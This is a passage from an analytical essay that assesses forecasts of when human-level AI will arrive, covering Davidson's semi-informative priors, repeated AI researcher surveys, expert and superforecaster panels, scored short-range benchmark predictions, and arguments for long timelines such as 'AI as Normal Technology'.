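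For 2020, when the brief came out, the same calculation gives about a 24% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. So the record of failure alone is consistent with a median arrival date many decades away, but under this rule it doesn't make arrival within 20 years "very unlikely".

Laplace's rule makes early success too likely, though. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy (Davidson, 2021), points out that the rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Very ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. The early chances also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

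### Starting from a more realistic chance

Davidson kept Laplace's basic method but replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson compared AGI with other difficult projects. The 11 ambitious technologies and scientific advances he listed took a median of 75 years to complete, though such a list leaves out projects that failed. A famous mathematical conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Inventions that transform work as much as AGI might are rarer still. He considered these comparisons weak, and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

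The table applies his formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next 20 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 2% |

How much people should learn from failure depends on what they expected. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/2, 70 years of failure reduce the annual chance to 1/72. If it was 1/300, they reduce it only to 1/370, because 70 years without success wouldn't surprise anyone who expected the work to take centuries.

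A very optimistic starting estimate can lead to a more pessimistic forecast later. In his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson describes someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, with a first-year chance of 1/2. By 2020 that person would have been more than 90% sure that AGI was impossible, and would have given it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. If they had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been about 6%.

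Counting calendar years also treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020, when many did. Davidson therefore tried measuring attempts by growth in total research, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so each coming year would contain more attempts than a typical past year. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining the methods, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about a 20% chance by 2100.

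These estimates support a long timeline much better than the brief's argument does. But the low numbers come mainly from the assumption that projects like AGI tend to take a very long time. Davidson says that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of it by 2036. He argues that someone could get below about 5% only if they had believed, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

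One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. That is too harsh if the aim is only to see what various assumptions imply, but it is fair to say that nobody can measure the number that most affects the answer.

Davidson also deliberately left AI's capabilities out of his method. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission could now make the estimates too low. They are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but readers in 2026 know much more.

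### Why experts struggle with this question

Grace's correction doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for distrusting experts, which comes from psychological research on expert judgement. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, soon find out whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. A chess player has all three advantages, and learns within hours whether a plan was bad. Someone forecasting human-level AI is predicting a single event that has never happened, and may retire before finding out whether they were right. The only clearly favourable feature Armstrong and Sotala found in the task was that people expect errors.

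Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that needs time and money but no fundamentally new idea, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Nobody can say when an insight will come, which is why mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters have argued that AI will match people once computers match the processing power of the brain. These forecasters treat AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that they often skip showing that no new insight is needed.

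John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, thought in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he expected this to take between five and 500 years. That range is useless for planning, but it described what anyone knew at the time more honestly than a single date would have.

Forecasters can still improve their chances of being right by defining what they are predicting, splitting it into parts, and setting out a model that other people can check. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from five case studies that models do better than expert judgement and that experts are generally overconfident.

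Examining the methods AI researchers use can also help. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the techniques then in use would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that this is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, those arguments were a better reason to doubt Simon's 20-year forecast than the failure of earlier forecasts, because few of those forecasts had reached their target dates. But Dreyfus was criticizing particular techniques, so someone would have to make the case again for today's very different systems.

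The lack of feedback is the hardest problem to fix, but forecasters can get some feedback by also making short-range predictions. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2046 has to wait 20 years to learn whether she was right. If she also predicts what AI will be able to do a year from now, she can test her model of progress much sooner, although a model that works for one year may still fail over twenty.

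## Surveys and short-range forecasts checked against results

Nobody can check yet whether human-level AI will arrive in 2047. But researchers can repeat a survey to see how such forecasts change, and forecasters who also predict next year's AI test scores can soon check those predictions.

In the longest-running survey, AI Impacts has asked researchers who published at leading AI conferences almost the same questions four times since 2016. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people). The numbers of researchers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio.

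| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The number of years in the last column fell by 27 while only eight years passed. It would have stayed at 20 if human-level AI had always seemed 20 years away.

Most of the change in the date came after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, and the date moved 12 years earlier. Some of that change may come from asking different people, because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. The date moved another five years earlier in the 2024 survey, but that shift is less likely to come from asking different people, because the 2024 survey also used six venues. AI Impacts didn't publish the 2024 results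 until September 2026, so the 2042 forecast was already old when it came out.

A forecaster who knows which way she will change her mind should change it now. If she gives a 40% chance of HLMI by 2037 but is sure she will say 55% after seeing next year's models, she already has good reason to say 55%. So if the researchers were forecasting well, the moves to earlier dates since 2022 must have come from progress that surprised them, and the trend is no reason to expect an even earlier date in the next survey. Otherwise, they were slow to take account of progress they could already see. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

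### Tasks and occupations

The same surveys give much later dates for the full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 105 years to 69 and then to 56.

Most of the gap must come from how the questions were worded or which questions came just before them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025, explains that respondents got randomly chosen versions of the questions, so those who answered about occupations differed only by chance from those who answered about tasks.

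The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what respondents think the world will look like between the two dates. Under the 2023 forecasts, machines would do every task, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people for two human generations before they could do every occupation. He suspects that respondents chose not to think about this too hard, in which case neither date is a carefully considered forecast.

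AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the 2023 survey by combining the answers about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual summary of the same survey gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, so the estimate for the late 2040s depends heavily on how one combines the answers. Individual researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

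Averaging the two forecasts doesn't solve the puzzle, because they probably can't both be right. But a range from 2048 to 2103 shows readers how little they can conclude from the survey.

### Who answered

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate can skew the results if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. If half of all AI researchers had short timelines and were twice as likely to reply as the other half, two thirds of the answers would come from them.

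To reduce nonresponse bias, AI Impacts hid the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. In 2023 it also looked up details of researchers who hadn't replied, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That comparison couldn't show whether researchers with similar careers but different views about AI responded at different rates, but hiding the topic makes it less likely that those views affected who replied.

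Another bias probably makes the survey's dates later than the whole field would give. The survey likely under-represents employees of the leading AI companies, who seem to expect faster progress, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

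The gap between company staff and the public is larger still. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff expectations are worth taking seriously because staff can see unreleased models. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and staff have a financial interest in being right.

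In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and their timelines were much shorter than those in any of the AI Impacts surveys. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier than doing every task more cheaply.

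In the same poll, 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% held both views. The two views are compatible, but holding both is odd because nobody knows how to predict when a breakthrough will come.

### Forecasting a panel's vote

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who answer new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, describes them as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

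The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Each group put the chance of AGI by then at 80%. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system that did almost all office work but was a poor lawyer wouldn't count as AGI.

The panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that such AI exists. This gives the question a clear answer even if experts never agree on exactly how to apply the definition. But some members may take years to be convinced, so a panellist might reasonably expect AGI itself to arrive earlier than the date she gave.

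The institute misreported the results of a similar question in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

But a share of the vote isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario and the other 77 the slow one should answer 23%. After criticism from the blogger titotal and others, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel. The post now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose rapid progress.

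Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. One critic pointed out that users of the public forecasting site Metaculus didn't expect such robots until mid-2032. A co-author of the panel's report replied that someone who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match. But this means the answers can't distinguish people who expected slow progress from people who expected almost none.

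The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. METR measures the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase the panel expected by December had happened within three weeks.

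The experts' forecasts also fit together poorly. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of that only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' two medians may come from different people, some experts may expect progress to slow, and few may have calculated the doubling time.

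### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored forecasts from a tournament held between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had been resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

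*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The subject experts had given the results a probability of only 21.4% on MATH, which contains competition mathematics, 25% on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and 43.5% on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

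If the three results were independent, those probabilities would imply only about a 2% chance of all three. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on all three, so it is fairer to count them as closer to one mistake. AI forecasters are famous for the opposite mistake, overestimating progress.

Superforecasters have since raised their ratings of AI's importance more than experts have. In 2025 and 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The larger rise is consistent with superforecasters learning from their errors, although the panel and the tournament may not have had the same members.

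### Predicting 2025

In a more recent test, the website AI Digest asked readers around the end of 2024 to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most of the 421 forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so they expected much faster AI progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

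| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
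| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive because some forecasters had to predict a much smaller rise than others. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record from 2% to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's reference figures.

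On the other three benchmarks, the median forecast was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which made the forecast look better, and later corrected it. Some forecasters had assumed that companies wouldn't want to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking contests might also be good at real attacks. Others don't seem to have looked at how fast scores had been rising.

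The forecasters also badly underestimated revenue, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters overestimated the growth in public concern, which hardly rose.

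The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of

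(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. These three forecasts score (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the weapons question did most of the damage. Many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts.

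### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the contest gives little reason to trust one group's timeline over the other's.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how well high scores predict performance on real work. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a model a well-defined problem and quick feedback, while a researcher at an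 AI company may have to work with millions of lines of code and several unfinished projects at once. A model could beat the human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do the researcher's job.

Bayes' rule shows how much one result should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the short-timeline view / chance of the result on the long-timeline view).

If a FrontierMath score of around 40% was equally likely under the short-timeline and long-timeline views, it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the score had a 30% chance under the short-timeline view and 25% under the long-timeline view, someone who started at 50% for each should move to about 55% for the short-timeline view. Reaching 90% would take about 12 independent results like that, all favoring the short-timeline view.

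Forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those with longer timelines, so benchmark scores should eventually provide some evidence about which group is right. One year's results were too few to do that, and some were above the forecasts and others below.

The survey also provides very little information about people who think human-level AI is many decades away, because hardly any of them took part. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI after 2030, but about four fifths of that half expected it by 2040. Equal accuracy between these groups is not evidence for or against the view of Malone and colleagues.

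Questions about what AI does outside tests would separate the views better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The programming data support him, since AI tools increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the number of releases, but revenue grew faster than even the short-timeline forecasters expected, which counts against him.

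Revenue is also an imperfect test, because a company pays for an AI tool whether the tool replaces an employee, helps her or sits mostly unused, and only replacement would show that AI can do her job. More informative questions for forecasters would be how many months of work an agent will complete at a real company without help, or how many people a support centre will employ per million customers. People with short and long timelines should give very different answers. They need such a test soon, because some of the best-known forecasters with short timelines moved their dates even earlier in autumn 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

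## "AI as Normal Technology" and the arguments for decades

Malone and colleagues based their long timeline on the failure of old forecasts, but other writers have since made stronger arguments for one. Some argue that people will take decades to put AI to full use, however capable it becomes. Others argue that AI still lacks abilities that most jobs need, or that the world can't keep supplying the power, chips and money that AI progress requires.

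### Why effects may lag behind inventions

The best-known case for a timeline of decades is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term allows for large effects. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new methods, such as large language models; the innovation that turns methods into products; and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades because firms and laws have to change too.

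Narayanan (2026) uses the electrification of factories as an example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers. A factory once had a single steam engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to work out that electricity lets a factory put power wherever it's needed, and to rearrange the building, the jobs and the training around that.

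Safety rules and institutions can slow things further. Narayanan notes that testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of people. If AI designed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow, most patients might not get it until the late 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

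Early figures on AI use also suggest slow diffusion. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, reports that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are from the first years after ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about AI use in 2026.

This is mainly a claim about AI's effects, not about when capabilities will arrive. The guide says that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, since their argument didn't depend on AI progress stalling. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects to the word "normal" because the future they describe includes AI able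 to make most of a chief executive's big decisions.

If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and takes 20 years to spread through the economy, a forecaster who said 2030 would be right, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument therefore doesn't support the MIT brief's date for human-level AI. It gives some support to the brief's conclusion that people and AI will work together for a long time, because a firm that hasn't yet reorganised might keep people even if AI alone would do better.

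One reply is that AI can speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's other systems and help train the staff. New firms can also build themselves around AI and take customers from firms that adopt it more slowly. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI was writing about 90% of the code changes less than a year after the target was announced.

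Narayanan would say that the company has adopted a tool but not adapted to it. He thinks the slowest stage has barely begun, even in software engineering. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a company where AI writes 90% of code changes hasn't started to adapt, it is unclear what observation in the next five years would count against the prediction.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

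Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They say AI speeds up execution, but better models alone won't automate the other two layers. In his talk, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. If so, by the bottleneck formula used for programmers, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

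The estimate of a third fits the data on software releases well, but the claim about the other layers looks too strong. Reviewing and testing code are part of delivery, and AI has already taken over much of the reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied. It hasn't taken over responsibility for what the company ships, which is a more plausible example of work that AI won't take over just by becoming more capable.

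Narayanan also said in the talk that AGI is already here in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, because people would gradually remove the other obstacles over "a couple of decades". Few people with long timelines would say that AGI has arrived, so his position shows that whether someone uses the term for today's models reveals little about how soon they expect the economy to change.

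The most important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. The 2025 guide said that researchers were nowhere close to it, but added in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from self-improvement. He expected self-improvement to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as a model's speed, and much less with creativity.

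In September, responding to figures on how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is different from making progress faster. He expected people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. But he said that "full" self-improvement, with no people involved, could break the balance between people and AI, and he suggested regulating it.

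METR tested part of this in November. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, that guess implies a rate of 1.2 without AI's help, so AI's help made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been otherwise.

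The evidence behind that guess is hard to judge. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR stressed its uncertainty, that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. The finding also fits Narayanan's view, because he expected AI to help most with well-specified tasks. His view would be harder to defend if AI also sped up research that is hard to specify.

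A small experiment by Narayanan's team suggests that this hadn't happened by the summer. The team gave AI agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and two machine-learning questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published their work on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't show much about AI research in general, and a newer model might do better.

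In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that people can test without waiting decades. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction compares AI with teams of people who may use simple software tools, so an AI that beat an unaided person wouldn't refute it. But if those tools include AI, a better forecasting program also improves the teams it has to beat, which makes the prediction much harder to refute.

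### Erdil on benchmarks and jobs

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Ege Erdil makes a claim about AI's capabilities. He expects human-level AI to take several decades because, according to Epoch AI, he doubts that high benchmark scores mean AI is close to that level.

Benchmark designers need tasks they can describe fully and grade easily. Suppose a job has 100 tasks and only 20 are like that. If AI goes from doing 10 of those 20 to doing 19, its benchmark score rises from 50% to 95%, but its share of the job rises only from 10% to 19%. Someone who looked only at the score would think AI could do almost all of the job.

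The length of the task also matters. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those results are from older models, and RE-Bench scores have risen a lot since. They still show that AI can outscore people on a short test of work where people would win if they had more time.

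Erdil's case also depends on how much computing power and data the remaining abilities need. Nobody knows the real figure, but suppose for illustration that three abilities are missing and AI gains each one only after a further tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, each ability takes about 1.7 years and all three take five. If growth slows to 30% a year, each takes almost nine years and all three take 26. The timeline for the same missing abilities can therefore be short or long, depending on when growth slows.

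Data could be a tighter limit. The internet holds a huge amount of finished writing and code, but few records of how a person ran a project for six months, including the mistakes. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how AI companies are trying to fill this gap by buying simulated workplaces, in which an expert has set a task, supplied the documents and spreadsheets, and written the marking rules. Models are then trained on these tasks, much as a chess engine is trained by playing against itself.

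The post puts this industry at $10 billion. If that were a year's spending, and the economy had 950 occupations with 20 tasks each, that would be more than $500,000 per task. So going through the economy task by task may be less absurd than it sounds. But a list of tasks leaves out much of what makes a worker useful, such as knowing which colleague to ask. Having to buy a practice course for each task also partly supports Erdil's view, since a new employee doesn't need one.

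### What critics said AI lacked

A related argument is that current AI lacks abilities it would need to reach human level. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Karpathy, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, emphasised continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The MIT brief cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised deep learning as unreliable. It also lists reasoning, creativity, social intelligence and dealing with the physical world among the missing abilities.

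The critics did not all set precise tests, but later results bear on most of their claims:

| What AI was said to lack | Later evidence | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar puzzles | From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months | Failed |
| Advanced mathematical reasoning | From about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months | Failed, at least where answers are easy to check |
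| Completing long projects | Agents ported Bun in 11 days, but failed at two open-ended research projects | Failed for well-specified projects, holds so far for open-ended ones |
| Reliability | Up by 5 to 10 percentage points in about two years | Holds |
| Learning on the job | Models still tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones | Holds, though there is no standard test |
| Household work | Robots succeed at 12% of real tasks | Holds |
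| Real understanding | None that both sides accept | Never testable as stated |

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike those it has seen. On ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of their attempts, while the best AI scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues still listed ARC-AGI-2 as a lasting human advantage in July 2026. By then its successor, ARC-AGI-3, was out, which puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments.

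OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. The lower score came from a standard harness used for every company's model. The higher score was achieved with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays.

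The table uses the lower figure because it gives a fair comparison between models. But an employer who wants to automate a job can use whatever harness works best, so the higher figure matters more there. The gap also suggests that part of what looked like missing intelligence was poor handling of memory, which engineers could fix without a new kind of model. Even so, a perfect score on puzzles doesn't show that a system could do a job.

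FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026 after finding errors in the wider collection, so the two scores in the table don't come from exactly the same problems. The improvement is far too large to result from this difference. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

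A computer can check the answers to these problems, and Narayanan expects AI to do best on problems of this kind. He said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great insights that connect distant fields. A few months later, according to Patel, an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 88 hours. If the result holds up, it counts against doubts about AI's creativity, although Patel attributes AI's success in mathematics largely to persistence.

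The MIT brief's criticism that many neural networks work only "most of the time" has held up much better than its doubts about reasoning. Narayanan's team measured whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible ones. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but can't predict when the second will fail.

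Long tasks make this worse. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which found that METR's results fit a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment. Its chance of finishing a task is then

0.5^(*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the length it completes half the time. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete only 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. An employer who needs 99% reliability would therefore see a much less capable worker than the headline figure suggests.

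Checking the work and retrying can recover much of the lost reliability. If an agent fails at random 30% of the time and a test catches every failure, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time. That helps explain why the agents did so well at porting Bun, which had a huge set of tests. Retrying doesn't help if the agent fails at the same tasks each time, or if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

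Researchers have made less progress on getting AI to learn from experience. A person who struggles with a problem can come back the next day with a better way of thinking about it. Narayanan says that today's AI can't do this, and that research on continual learning has mostly focused on keeping models from forgetting what they know. A model can keep notes and read them later, which may be enough for many jobs. Whether that counts as learning matters less than whether the model's work improves over its first hundred weeks at a firm, which a company could measure.

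The figure for household robots comes from the 2026 AI Index, as reported by Margondai and colleagues. It is strong evidence that AI can't yet do every human task, but we can infer little from it about office work, and it doesn't show that robots must lag for decades. In one essay, Narayanan dismisses Moravec's paradox, the idea that physical skills are especially hard for machines, as "neither true nor useful". In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list that essay among their most important.

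LeCun's claim is harder to check because it concerns the method rather than any particular ability. Language models could pass many tests and still need something else to reach human level. If a future system combined a language model with a new kind of memory, LeCun's supporters and critics could both claim to have been right. The brief's remark that a translation program "has no idea what is being said" is also hard to check, because it doesn't specify what result would show that a program did understand.

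### Limits on power, chips and money

Much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power, which can't keep growing at the same rate forever. Malone and colleagues reported in 2020 that the computing power needed to train large models was doubling every three and a half months. Six more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 1.6 million. If costs had grown in step, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would now cost nearly $8 trillion.

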